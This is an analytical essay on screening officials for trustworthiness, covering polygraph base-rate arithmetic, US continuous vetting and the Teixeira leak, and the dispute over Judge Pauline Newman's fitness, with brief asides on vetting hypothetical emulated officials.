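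Reinvestigation probably deters some spying and also gives agencies false reassurance. It seems likely to deter people who are tempted but cautious, and there may be many of them, but nobody has measured the effect. It does much less to deter people with strong convictions or strong nerves. The harm from false reassurance is better documented, though mainly by one case, and looks easier to avoid. The CIA could have given Ames's 1991 polygraph examiner the background report, and treated a passed test as one piece of evidence to be weighed against his bank deposits.

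Ames knew by 1991 that the CIA had settled into a five-year cycle, and he used the time to prepare his gift letter. Surprise reviews would have made this harder and might have deterred him more, since the unexpected review had worried him most. In 1990, investigators urgently wanted to review him but delayed because an early review would have tipped him off. If reviews at irregular times had been normal, they could have examined him as soon as they had the evidence.

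## Polygraph screening and the arithmetic of false alarms

Ames passed two polygraph examinations while spying for the Soviet Union, and Montes passed one while spying for Cuba. These cases don't show how often the polygraph is wrong, partly because nobody publishes long reports on loyal employees who failed it. The arithmetic needed to work that out also applies to any review that looks for a few untrustworthy people among many trustworthy ones.

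The polygraph is a well-studied example because of a dispute at the Department of Energy. In 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets, the department began using polygraphs to screen laboratory staff who were not under suspicion. Many of the scientists objected that the test was unsound. The department paid for a review of the evidence, which the National Research Council published as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

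### What a screening test involves

In the Energy Department's polygraph examination, the examiner went through the questions with the employee before attaching the sensors. He then asked yes-or-no questions such as "Have you been involved in espionage against the United States?", along with control questions so that he could compare the reactions. Each run through the questions took four to seven minutes, and the whole examination took about two and a half hours if nothing came up. The examiner then reported a significant response, no significant response, or no opinion.

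No bodily reaction is unique to lying. A loyal physicist afraid of losing her job may react strongly to the question about espionage, and a calm spy may not. The examiner therefore needs a threshold for how strong a reaction must be before the employee fails. Under a strict threshold, employees fail for fairly small reactions, while under a lenient one they fail only for large ones.

### The chance that a flagged person is guilty

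Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. At a strict threshold, 80 percent of the spies fail (the test's sensitivity), but so do 16 percent of the loyal employees (its false-positive rate).

Eight of the 10 spies fail, and so do about 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees. A person who fails therefore has an 8 in 1,606 chance of being a spy, or about 1 in 200.

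The same calculation works for a test of any accuracy and a group of any size. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

chance that a flagged person is guilty = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The top of the fraction is the share of all employees who are guilty and fail. The bottom is the share who fail for any reason, the same sum that gave the nuclear program's removal rate. In the example, the top is 0.8 × 0.001, or 0.0008, and the bottom is 0.0008 plus 0.16 × 0.999, or about 0.1606. Dividing gives about 0.005, or 1 in 200 again.

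Only half of one percent of the people who fail the test are spies, even though 80 percent of spies fail it. Most people find this surprising because the test gives the right answer for about 84 percent of the people who take it. It is natural to mistake the chance that a spy will fail for the chance that a person who fails is a spy, and so to conclude that someone who fails is probably guilty.

The numbers come from a table in the National Research Council's report, which also gives results for a lenient threshold. The last row can be calculated from the others.

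| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Both columns describe the same test, which has an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that if an examiner tested one liar and one truthful person, the liar would have the more suspicious chart 90 percent of the time. A coin toss would score 0.50. The lenient threshold flags only 39 loyal employees, but 8 of the 10 spies keep their access.

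The table also shows how little an agency learns when someone passes. Before the test, the chance that a given employee is a spy is 1 in 1,000. After she passes at the lenient threshold, it is 8 in 9,959, or about 1 in 1,245. An employer who relaxes because someone passed is making the same mistake the CIA made with Ames.

### Why the polygraph does better with criminal suspects

The base rate matters more than either the test's accuracy or its threshold. Police normally give a polygraph test to someone they already suspect. The same test looks excellent in the National Research Council's comparison group of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom were guilty. The next table gives the chance that a person who fails is guilty. The top and bottom rows match the council's examples, and the middle rows apply the formula to other base rates.

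| Share of those tested who are guilty | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

A detective and a security officer could therefore honestly report quite different experiences with the same machine. The table also helps explain why the nuclear program had more success with drug users than with spies. If 27 percent of the people tested had recently used drugs, the rate in the 1980 survey, then even with a test as poor as the polygraph at its strict threshold, about two-thirds of those flagged would be recent users.

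Nobody knows the base rate of spies. The National Research Council thought it was almost certainly far below 1 percent in the security agencies, even if there were ten times as many serious cases as the press had reported. The rate would be much higher for lesser offenses, such as telling a spouse something classified.

### The evidence behind the report

The council's committee based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies, most of which it judged to fall below the standard that the main American science agencies normally require for funding. All 57 tested people about a specific incident, usually a mock crime in a laboratory, where volunteers had little to lose by failing. In studies of real suspects, researchers often could not establish independently who was lying, and some examiners already knew the evidence in the case.

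The National Research Council reported a median accuracy index of 0.86 across the laboratory results. The committee concluded that tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least with people untrained in beating them. It also thought the published figures were too high, so it was deliberately favoring the polygraph when it used 0.90 in its table.

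Only one field study dealt directly with the accuracy of screening job applicants, and it was flawed. One reason the committee expected screening to be less accurate than a test about a known event is that the questions have to be vague. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but an employee asked whether she has ever disclosed classified information may remember a careless remark at a conference and wonder whether it counts. Another employee who made the same remark may never think of it, so two equally loyal people could react differently.

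The other reason is that the answers are hard to check. In a theft case, the police may eventually find the stolen goods. But if an employee denies ever having spied and passes the test, the agency will usually never learn whether the denial was true, so it cannot find out how often its examiners are right. The committee found that the agencies did not even collect their results in a form that would let anyone try to measure this.

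### Countermeasures

People can also try to beat the test. The National Research Council found that a person can consciously alter every reaction the polygraph records, and that under some laboratory conditions this let liars pass. It did not know whether a well-trained examiner would notice. Its committee asked the agencies for classified research on the question, including a secret briefing, but received nothing that settled it.

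This worries me less for the ordinary employee than for the professional.

Agents of foreign intelligence services have the strongest reason to learn countermeasures and the best teachers, as Montes's practice sessions in Cuba suggest. The council's table assumes that nobody uses countermeasures, so a real agency might miss more than two spies in ten even at the strict threshold.

### Admissions and deterrence

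Agencies have chosen lenient thresholds. The Defense Department reported in 2001 that 290 of 8,784 people, or 3 percent, had reacted significantly or volunteered substantive information during counterintelligence polygraphs. At the National Research Council's strict threshold, about 1,400 would have failed. When the FBI tested some 700 of its staff after Hanssen's arrest, fewer than 1 percent had results it could not resolve. The council thought most spies would pass tests run this way.

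Defenders of screening reply that its main value is in the admissions it prompts. A polygraph examination includes a long interview, and people who believe the machine will expose a lie admit things. A congressional research office found in 1983 that the National Security Agency's clearance officials cared more about these admissions than about the test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The CIA also cited classified research in the polygraph's favor, which the office did not review. Officials from several agencies told the council that polygraphs revealed more disqualifying conduct than background checks did.

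The admissions are real but not always important. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on 27 years at the CIA, some of them overseeing vetting. He describes strong applicants who, when told that their chart showed an anomaly, volunteered minor security lapses or casual drug use from decades earlier. None of these admissions would have disqualified them, but they changed how much the agency trusted them.

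Admissions also do not show that the polygraph can detect lies. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested on a working polygraph than on an inert machine they believe is one. A spy who knows this has little reason to confess. Deterrence also depends on people believing that the polygraph works, and the council found hardly any research on how much it deters. The council suggested that random tests probably deter more than tests at fixed intervals, which fits what Ames said about the examination he had not expected.

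The agencies' argument is reasonable as a case for occasional, unpredictable interviews. But it works best if employees overrate the polygraph and security officers do not, and security officers are employees who take the test themselves. The council's committee talked to officials in several agencies and thought many of them believed that passing the test cleared a person.

### Research since 2003

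Researchers still disagree about the polygraph's accuracy. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the research published since the council's report and concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the report's conclusions still stood. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) were more favorable in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, which combined 138 datasets. They found that the test can be accurate and saw no sign that unfavorable studies had gone unpublished, though they acknowledged problems in the profession that lower the test's accuracy in the field. One of the three worked for Converus, which sells lie-detection tests.

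Which side is right hardly matters for screening, because the profession's own estimate leads to nearly the same result as its critics' table. *Polygraph accuracy*, a page on a British polygraph trade site, converts the 2021 result into an accuracy index of about 0.91, almost exactly what the council assumed in its table. For screening tests, it cites an American Polygraph Association figure of about 85 percent. If examiners correctly judged 85 percent of spies and 85 percent of loyal employees, and 1 in 1,000 employees were a spy, only 1 in 177 of those who failed would be a spy.

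### Policy since 2003

The Energy Department at first kept its screening program, and its secretary argued that this was consistent with the council's advice because a failed test led only to further investigation. Senators objected, and in October 2006 the department began to require a specific cause for screening an employee, except in some random tests. The number of people it expected to test fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service.

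Elsewhere the polygraph has become more popular again. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered a wave of tests across the executive branch to find people responsible for minor leaks. O'Neill, citing press reports, writes that investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff in August 2026 over leaks about the Iran war.

A leak inquiry is a better use of the polygraph than routine screening, since the questions can be specific and the base rate is higher. But if one of the 50 was the leaker, about eight innocent people would still fail under the council's strict threshold, and anyone who failed would have about a 9 percent chance of being guilty. If the leaker was not among the 50, everyone who failed would be innocent.

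The Pentagon is also trying to improve the test. According to Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026), its budget documents list $31 million for a modernized polygraph, including scoring algorithms and thermal cameras that look for signs of stress. Officials had described AI tools for analyzing text, voices and faces. After critics objected, the agency that vets clearance holders said the current project did not include chatbot-style models or analysis of voices and facial expressions.

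Dropping those tools was probably wise. Defense News reports research finding that AI has about a 50:50 chance of catching a lie from speech, voice or face. If liars and truthful people are equally likely to fail a test, *s* equals *f* in the formula, and the chance that someone who fails is guilty is the base rate. The agency would learn nothing from the result but might still act on it.

### Why a flag should lead only to a second look

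The same problem would affect a psychiatric interview, a search of bank records or any other review for something rare. For at least half of the people a review flags to be guilty, its false-positive rate must be no higher than *s* × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*), where *s* is its sensitivity and *b* is the base rate. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sensitivity of 80 percent, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 loyal person in 1,250. Under the simple statistical model behind the council's table, a test would need an accuracy index of about 0.998 to meet that limit. A test with an index of 0.90 could reach the same precision only by using a threshold so lenient that it would catch about 4 spies in every 1,000. The model is unreliable at such extremes, so these figures are rough, but a somewhat different model would not make the polygraph accurate enough.

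An agency can avoid this choice if failing the test leads only to another, better check. Doctors screen for breast cancer this way: mammograms wrongly flag many healthy women, but a biopsy then settles most of the doubtful cases. The National Research Council recommended using the polygraph, if at all, only in this way, but it knew of no more accurate test to use as the second check. The remaining option was a detailed investigation, which is expensive. If each investigation took a month, one investigator would need about 134 years to get through the 1,606 people who failed. If reading a person's bank and travel records took a day, seven investigators could finish in a year.

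The second look also has to use different evidence. Repeating the polygraph would not help much, because an employee who was nervous the first time will probably be nervous again. At the Energy Department, follow-up inquiries almost always cleared the employee unless he had confessed. That may be because nearly all the employees were innocent, or because investigators had no good way of identifying the few who were not.

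A second look should also do very little harm to the person under review. The CIA at one point had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results and effectively suspended them, some for years. A later commission said this had "a devastating effect on morale". Even loyal officers who have seen this happen to a colleague have good reason to fear the test.

A government with only a few emulated officials would be in a better position than the Energy Department. At the strict threshold, a review of ten loyal officials would wrongly flag one or two, and the government could investigate each thoroughly, although the false alarms would add up if it repeated the review often. The strict threshold would also make sense because one disloyal official could do so much harm. But with only ten officials to check, the government might do better to skip the first test and investigate them all.

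## Continuous vetting of clearances and the Teixeira leak

Since 2018 the US government has been building a system of continuous vetting, in which computers check clearance holders' records all year round, between reinvestigations or instead of them. The system produces flags, which are useful mainly as reasons to look more closely. Under the old schedule, an arrest or a bankruptcy could go unnoticed for years, and continuous vetting can reveal it much sooner. But it did not detect Jack Teixeira, a young airman who leaked classified documents while several of his supervisors knew that something was wrong.

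### From reinvestigations to record checks

Continuous vetting is a central part of Trusted Workforce 2.0. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025), the reform started in 2018 with an effort to reduce a backlog of background investigations. The director of national intelligence and senior officials from the White House budget office, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon lead the council. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does most of the vetting and, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025), makes 85 percent of federal clearance decisions.

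In December 2024 David Cattler, then DCSA's director, told reporters that the agency had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders in continuous vetting (Defense One, 2025). The government is now adding people who have no access to secrets. By June 2026 it had enrolled 78 percent of everyone it vets, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for that spring. The rate was 54 percent for staff in "public trust" jobs, in which misconduct could damage confidence in the government without endangering national security.

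At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Agencies had scheduled 7,716 of them in the first three months of 2025 and only 73 in the spring of 2026. The president's order requiring periodic reinvestigation is still in force. According to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job board for people with clearances, since 2020 the government has treated enrollment in continuous vetting as meeting that requirement. Cleared contractors still fill in a long questionnaire every five years, and clearance holders must still report matters such as foreign contacts themselves.

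### How an alert becomes a decision

DCSA says it checks criminal, terrorism and financial databases, as well as public records. Continuous vetting also uses information from the person's own agency and from investigations that are triggered by a particular event or due at a set time. The government is introducing it in three stages, each with more sources than the last. Clearance holders are at the second stage, and the council expects to move them to the third in fiscal year 2028.

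Suppose police arrest a cleared engineer named Cole for drunk driving and take his fingerprints. An FBI service called Rap Back matches them to the prints on file from his vetting and notifies the government. DCSA staff then have to check that the record is Cole's and whether Cole or anyone else has already reported the arrest. If nobody has, the alert counts as "actionable", meaning that it contains new information to review. DCSA (2026) announced in February that it was extending Rap Back to the wider contractor workforce.

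The reviewer may decide that the arrest needs no further action or ask for an investigation, which might include interviews with Cole and people who know him. Officials called adjudicators then decide whether he keeps his clearance. If they propose to take it away, he receives a written statement of reasons and can reply.

### What the official figures show

Late in 2025, continuous vetting was producing about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every hundred people enrolled, according to the Performance Accountability Council. At that rate, a hundred people would generate about 23 alerts over five years, the old interval between Top Secret reinvestigations. Some people would generate more than one, so fewer than 23 of the hundred would come up for review.

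The total number of alerts has risen and fallen sharply. Czyz (2026), a GAO director, testified to Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that alerts requiring review had grown from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones measured the bars on the council's unlabeled chart and estimated that alerts peaked at about 125,000 that summer, then fell to about 50,000 in the last quarter of 2025 and were at 53,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

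The council has not explained the drop. Enrollment rose over the same months, and clearance holders' behavior is very unlikely to have improved enough in one quarter to cut alerts by more than half. The more likely cause is a change in how DCSA filters or counts alerts, or a one-time batch of old problems that came to light in 2025. Either would make the alert total a poor measure of how trustworthy the workforce is.

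The Performance Accountability Council's progress reports for fiscal year 2026 do not give the share of alerts that proved valid or the number of people who lost a clearance because of one. The best available clue is the number of alerts waiting for a follow-up investigation, which rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. DCSA must therefore have sent at least 18,000 alerts for investigation in those three months. That would be about a third of new alerts if they arrived at the previous quarter's rate, though some of the 18,000 may have been older.

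Very few continuous vetting alerts can involve espionage. The system has lately produced about 200,000 actionable alerts a year, while only about two new spies a year become known. Even if each of them set off an alert, only about one alert in 100,000 would concern a spy. Most alerts are presumably about debts, arrests and the like, which an employer may have good reason to know about anyway.

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problems three years earlier than reinvestigation did for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret jobs, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret jobs. The three-year figure appears to be half the reinvestigation interval, which is the average wait for the next reinvestigation if problems arise at random times. Jones cites a 2017 official guide that had extended the Top Secret interval to six years. The seven-year figure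 is harder to explain, because half of the ten-year Secret interval is only five years. Reinvestigations that ran several years late could account for the difference.

Both estimates can apply only to problems that continuous vetting finds. They give no indication of how many it misses.

### Delay, cost and unreliable data

The reform depends on a new computer system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which the Pentagon began developing in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. Czyz testified that the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems by the end of fiscal year 2024 and expected to spend another $2.2 billion on NBIS by 2031. The Pentagon now aims to finish development in fiscal year 2027, and the date for completing the whole reform has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

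GAO judged the program's newest cost estimate reliable but not its schedule, because the program had not worked out which tasks would hold up all the others if they ran late. NBIS officials replied that setting a fixed sequence of tasks would misrepresent the flexible way they develop software. GAO's criticism is more convincing because the officials have a record of missing dates.

Until NBIS is ready, continuous vetting runs on older systems. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed reported that the delays had disrupted continuous vetting. In May 2025, GAO's *Federal Workforce* reported that the council expected to enroll all public trust staff by that October. By June 2026, it had enrolled just over half of them. The council rates its own progress on managing risk, the goal that covers continuous vetting, as "poor". It lowered the rating from "fair" early in 2026.

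Agencies' reporting is also weak. GAO checked the clearance data that seven agencies supplied for the spring of 2024 and found 86 percent of their continuous vetting data inaccurate or incomplete. These errors do not necessarily affect the alert totals, which DCSA appears to count itself, but they do affect the figures that the office of the director of national intelligence uses to oversee the agencies. That office neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations. In July 2026 GAO still listed personnel vetting among the areas needing the office's prompt attention.

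Much of what the council measures reliably is speed and enrollment. To show whether continuous vetting works, it would also need to publish how many alerts were mistaken, how many led to action, and how many people later found to be untrustworthy had never triggered an alert. GAO planned to issue two reviews of continuous vetting in the fall of 2026, which may include some of these figures.

Early detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. In September 2026, the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that staff had kept sensitive jobs despite known concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). Department officials denied that these employees had gone years without proper vetting.

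### Objections about privacy and fairness

A vetting file can contain a person's debts, psychiatric treatment and foreign relatives, and continuous vetting keeps adding to it. In 2015 hackers broke into the federal personnel office's systems and compromised information on more than 22 million people, including their vetting files. Biometric Update, a trade publication, warns that foreign intelligence services could use such data to choose whom to coerce or recruit.

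Defenders of continuous vetting can reply that the government kept these files long before the program began, and that NBIS is the more secure replacement for the systems the hackers entered. The council also reports that DCSA has adopted GAO's earlier advice on cybersecurity. But NBIS isn't finished, and the older systems were still on the personnel office's network in February 2026. In December 2025, GAO issued a restricted report on the cybersecurity measures the Pentagon still needed to take.

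Another objection is that the government monitors millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Clearance holders sign releases that permit the checks, although they would lose their jobs if they refused. Someone who accepts access to nuclear secrets can reasonably expect this much scrutiny. The case for monitoring is much weaker for staff in low-risk jobs, whom the government plans to enroll by September 2028. They could do far less harm, and each group added would increase the number of mistaken alerts.

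The complaint about fairness comes mostly from contractors, about 948,000 of whom are enrolled. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reported in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some of them from moving to new jobs or programs. An industry representative asked how long alerts normally take to resolve and wanted companies' security officers to help. DCSA replied that it was collecting more information on how it handles alerts and that it had trouble contacting some of the people concerned.

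Blocking a transfer over an unresolved alert penalizes a person before anyone has decided whether they did anything wrong, much like the CIA's treatment of officers with unresolved polygraphs. The backlog of follow-up investigations has tripled in a few months, so the delays are probably getting longer. Involving company security officers might speed up the process, but it would also reveal employees' debts and divorces to their employers. DCSA could do more good by setting a deadline after which a minor alert no longer blocks a transfer.

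Continuous vetting is also fairer in some ways than the system it replaced. It applies the same record checks to popular and unpopular employees, whereas a commander can be lenient to a friend. Someone whose debts come to light after three months may be able to deal with them before they become a reason to revoke a clearance.

### What Teixeira's supervisors knew

Airman First Class Jack Teixeira, 21, was an information technology specialist in the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. He posted classified information for a small group on Discord, an online chat platform, and copies later spread much more widely. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty the next year and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. The Air Force's inspector general investigated his unit separately from the criminal case and published the findings in December 2023 (U.S.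 Air Force, *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit*).

CBS News reported that at least three supervisors knew of as many as four security incidents involving Teixeira between July 2022 and January 2023, but none knew that he was posting online. Colleagues had seen him viewing or discussing intelligence that, according to Military Times (2023), his job gave him no reason to access. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) describes him writing on Post-it notes, which he was told to shred. Superiors ordered him to stop seeking out intelligence, but he continued.

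People in the unit wrote memos about the incidents. After one incident, they discussed what to tell security officials and gave them what the inspector general called a "substantially minimized version," without the earlier memos, according to ABC 17 News. The security officials took no further action. Apparently, no one above the squadron was ever fully informed of the incidents.

The inspector general concluded that three people who understood their duty to report had intentionally failed to do so. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that on at least one occasion the reason was fear that officials might "overreact". The nuclear force had a similar problem, with commanders suspending people over sprained ankles. A supervisor who expects security officials to treat curiosity as espionage may well prefer to give a quiet warning. That was the wrong choice in this case, but nobody publishes the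 cases in which a quiet warning was enough.

The Independent reported that the investigation also found staff could access classified documents without supervision. *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) lists the deliberate failure to report and the unit's poor security culture as primary contributing factors. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander.

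The inspector general thought that if any of the three had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leaks by several months. This seems right, since about nine months passed between the first known incident and his arrest. The discipline may encourage other supervisors to report such incidents, but it could also discourage some from writing memos, which were among the best evidence of who had known what.

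Automated checks would have found little evidence of the leak. Clearance holders had moved to continuous vetting in the early 2020s, so Teixeira was probably enrolled. But reading files outside his job and copying some of them onto a Post-it note would have created no entry in a police, court or credit database, and a private chat group isn't a public record. The old system would have done no better, because at 21 he would have been years away from his first reinvestigation.

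The classified network may well have recorded which files Teixeira opened, and anyone who compared such a log with his duties could have seen the mismatch. Such checks can also be automated if an agency keeps the logs and someone has defined what each employee needs to read. Those needs are hard to define for an information technology specialist, who may have a good work reason to open almost any file.

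### Which delays get shorter

The time between someone's misconduct and the government's response has three parts:

delay = *L* + *W* + *A*

*L* is the time until the misconduct leaves a record in a source that the government checks. *W* is the wait until the next check, and *A* is the time officials take to understand the record and act on it. Under a ten-year schedule, *W* averages five years. Continuous vetting cuts *W* to days or weeks but does not shorten *L*, and it can lengthen *A* if alerts arrive faster than staff can investigate them. If the misconduct never leaves such a record, *L* never ends and checking more often makes no difference.

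Here is how the formula applies to some of the people who got through earlier reviews.

| Person | Main warning signs | Who or what held them | Effect of frequent record checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | House bought for cash, large deposits | Property and bank records | Probably an earlier alert, but the CIA was also slow to act |
| Ana Montes | A colleague's suspicions | The colleague and one investigator | Little or none |
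| Bruce Ivins | Homicidal plans, delusional thoughts | Clinicians and a friend | Little or none |
| Shyam Drizpaul | Heavy drinking, strange claims | Shipmates | Little, unless police had arrested him |
| Jack Teixeira | Reading and copying intelligence | Supervisors and their memos | Little or none |

Ames is the only one of the five whom record checks would probably have exposed sooner, and even then he might have kept his access for a long time. The table makes record checks look weaker than they are, because it would not include a technician who was quietly transferred after an alert.

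Replacing reinvestigation also has a drawback that the official figures don't reflect. Investigators will now usually interview a Top Secret holder's colleagues and neighbors only after an alert. Suppose 100 Top Secret holders become unreliable, of whom 60 leave a record and 40 show it only in their behavior. If reinvestigation caught all 60, plus 10 of the others through interviews, it would find 70 people after an average of two and a half years. Record checks alone would find the 60 within weeks but miss the 10 found through interviews, who might include the most dangerous, since most recent spies took no money. Occasional interviews at irregular times would catch some of them.

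An agency could run automated checks on an emulated official every subjective hour, however fast she ran, so *W* need not be a problem. But people would still have to decide what each alert meant. If that took them 30 days and she ran at *k* = 100, she would spend more than eight subjective years in office before they decided, unless they paused or slowed her in the meantime.

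## Who may judge a serving official unfit: the case of Judge Pauline Newman

A commander can take a missile technician off the job, but some of the officials whose fitness matters most have no superior with that power. A US federal judge holds office for life, and only Congress can remove her, by impeachment. When Judge Pauline Newman's colleagues came to doubt her mental fitness, they had no simple way to settle the question. They opened a formal case in March 2023, and by October 2026 nobody had established whether she was fit.

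### The complaint and the refusal

Newman joined the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent, trade and veterans' cases, in 1984. She has written more than 300 dissents there, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court declines to take up suspended 98-year-old judge's bid*. Chief Judge Kimberly Moore suggested that she retire or take a lighter caseload, but Newman refused both. Several colleagues also tried to discuss her fitness with her, but she declined or quickly ended the conversation, according to the first suspension order, the Federal Circuit Judicial Council's *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2023).

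Under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980, federal judges discipline one another. A chief judge can open a complaint herself, a special committee investigates it, and the circuit's judicial council, made up of its own judges, decides. Chief Judge Moore opened the complaint against Newman, citing health problems in 2021, a fainting episode in 2022 and the worries of judges and staff that Newman could not keep up with her work. Moore and two other judges then formed the special committee, which ordered Newman to take neurological and neuropsychological tests, hand over medical records and sit for an interview.

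Newman refused, and the committee turned to the refusal itself, which it found to be misconduct. In September 2023 the council barred her from hearing new cases for a year but let her finish those she already had. It renewed the ban in September 2024 and again in August 2025.

The council could instead have declared Newman disabled. A majority of its members would have had to sign a certificate to the president, who could then have appointed an additional judge. The council said it could not do this without the test results, though it had enough evidence to keep her from new cases for three years.

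If refusing an examination carried no penalty, any judge could end an investigation into her own mental fitness by declining to take part. But someone who can order an examination and suspend anyone who refuses can come close to suspending people at will. The safeguards therefore need to cover the order to be examined as well as the final verdict.

### Her experts and theirs

More than a dozen court employees gave statements describing confusion, memory loss, agitation and apparent paranoia in Newman, according to the renewal order, the Federal Circuit Judicial Council's *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2025). One computer technician reported "significant mental deterioration" over the previous year. At first Newman's lawyers dismissed the statements as "petty grievances" without disputing particular incidents. Two years later they argued that a new login system explained her trouble with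 computers, but the technicians had described problems that began well before the court introduced that system.

Newman's own evidence came from three doctors who examined her and concluded that she had no disability. IPWatchdog's *Special Committee Charges Newman with ‘Serious Misconduct’, Blames Her for Delayed Transcript* (2023) reported that one of them, the neurologist Ted Rothstein, found her cognitive function "sufficient to continue her participation in her court's proceedings." In 2024 another, the neurosurgeon Aaron Filler, interviewed her, scanned the blood flow in her brain and judged her able to do her job.

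The special committee hired three other experts, who reviewed Filler's report without examining Newman and disagreed with it. Filler accepted that his scan could not rule out every kind of impairment. Rothstein testified that doctors don't use such scans to assess impairment, and that he had advised Newman to take the neuropsychological tests. Her medical records contained several notes of memory impairment.

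The council's order that Newman take the tests was probably justified. They take a day and involve no surgery or injections, and her own expert had recommended them. They would also have been more informative than a polygraph of a laboratory physicist, because cognitive impairment is much more common among people in their nineties than spying is among laboratory staff. If a third of judges Newman's age were impaired, a test that caught 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the others would be right about 71 percent of the judges it flagged. If 1 in 1,000 laboratory employees were spies, a polygraph with the same error rates would be right about only half of one percent of the employees it flagged.

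None of this means that Newman is impaired. A lucid person might refuse an examination by experts her accusers chose, especially if she thought they had already made up their minds.

### Whether suspension amounts to removal

Newman argued that a suspension the council can renew every year is a removal, which only Congress may carry out. The Act allows a council to stop assigning cases to a judge "on a temporary basis for a time certain." In March 2026 a national committee of judges, the Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability, ruled against her (*In re Complaint No. 23-90015*, 2026). It reasoned that the power to decide cases belongs to the courts and not to each judge. Newman still had her title, salary, office and a law clerk, and each renewal had an end date. She could also end the suspension herself by taking the tests, as the council had pointed out.

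Patently-O's *Judge Newman Asks the Supreme Court to Intervene* (2026) argues that her colleagues have removed her "in every practical respect," without impeachment or a finding of disability. That description seems right, even if the committee was right about the law. A judge's influence comes from deciding cases, and an official who keeps her salary but can no longer make any decisions doesn't hold the office in the sense that matters for control.

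The committee did suggest a limit on renewals. It upheld the second one because the council had considered much new evidence, including Filler's report, so a resolution was still possible. It might have been less willing to uphold an order renewed every year on the same evidence.

### Who could overrule her colleagues

In May 2023 Newman sued Moore and the council. The court of appeals in Washington ruled against her in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *DC Circuit Rejects Judge Newman’s Appeal in Suspension Case* (2025), the court could consider only whether the Act was unconstitutional as written. She could challenge how her colleagues had applied it to her only before a judicial council or the Judicial Conference, the courts' national policy body. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Kills Judge Newman’s Appeal While Hinting at Constitutional Problems* (2025) reported that the judges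 nevertheless called her questions "important and serious." In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Newman also asked for judges from a different circuit to handle the complaint. Her lawyers accused her colleagues of trying to silence a frequent dissenter, and those colleagues were also witnesses to her behavior. The appeals court had considered this sort of worry in a 1987 case about another judge, and thought the greater danger was that judges would be too sympathetic to one of their own. That may usually be so, but a system that relies on sympathy between colleagues offers little protection to a judge who has lost it, and in Newman's case Moore had opened the complaint, helped investigate it and belonged to the council that ruled on it.

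The council refused to transfer the case. It argued that the only question so far was whether Newman had to take the tests, and said it would reconsider once somebody had to decide whether she was disabled. In 2024 the national committee found that the refusal was not an abuse of discretion (Fed Circuit Blog, 2024), and it upheld the refusal again in 2026. But it warned that having the same judges act as witnesses, investigators and adjudicators on the question of disability might be too unfair.

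The refusal to transfer the case was lawful but probably a mistake. Newman had consistently said she would take an examination if another circuit ran the case. She may have been bluffing, but the council would have lost very little by transferring the case and would have found out whether she meant it. Fix the Court's *The 28 Times (And Counting) a Judicial Misconduct Complaint Has Been Transferred* (2024), a list that the advocacy group has since updated, shows that such transfers are an established practice.

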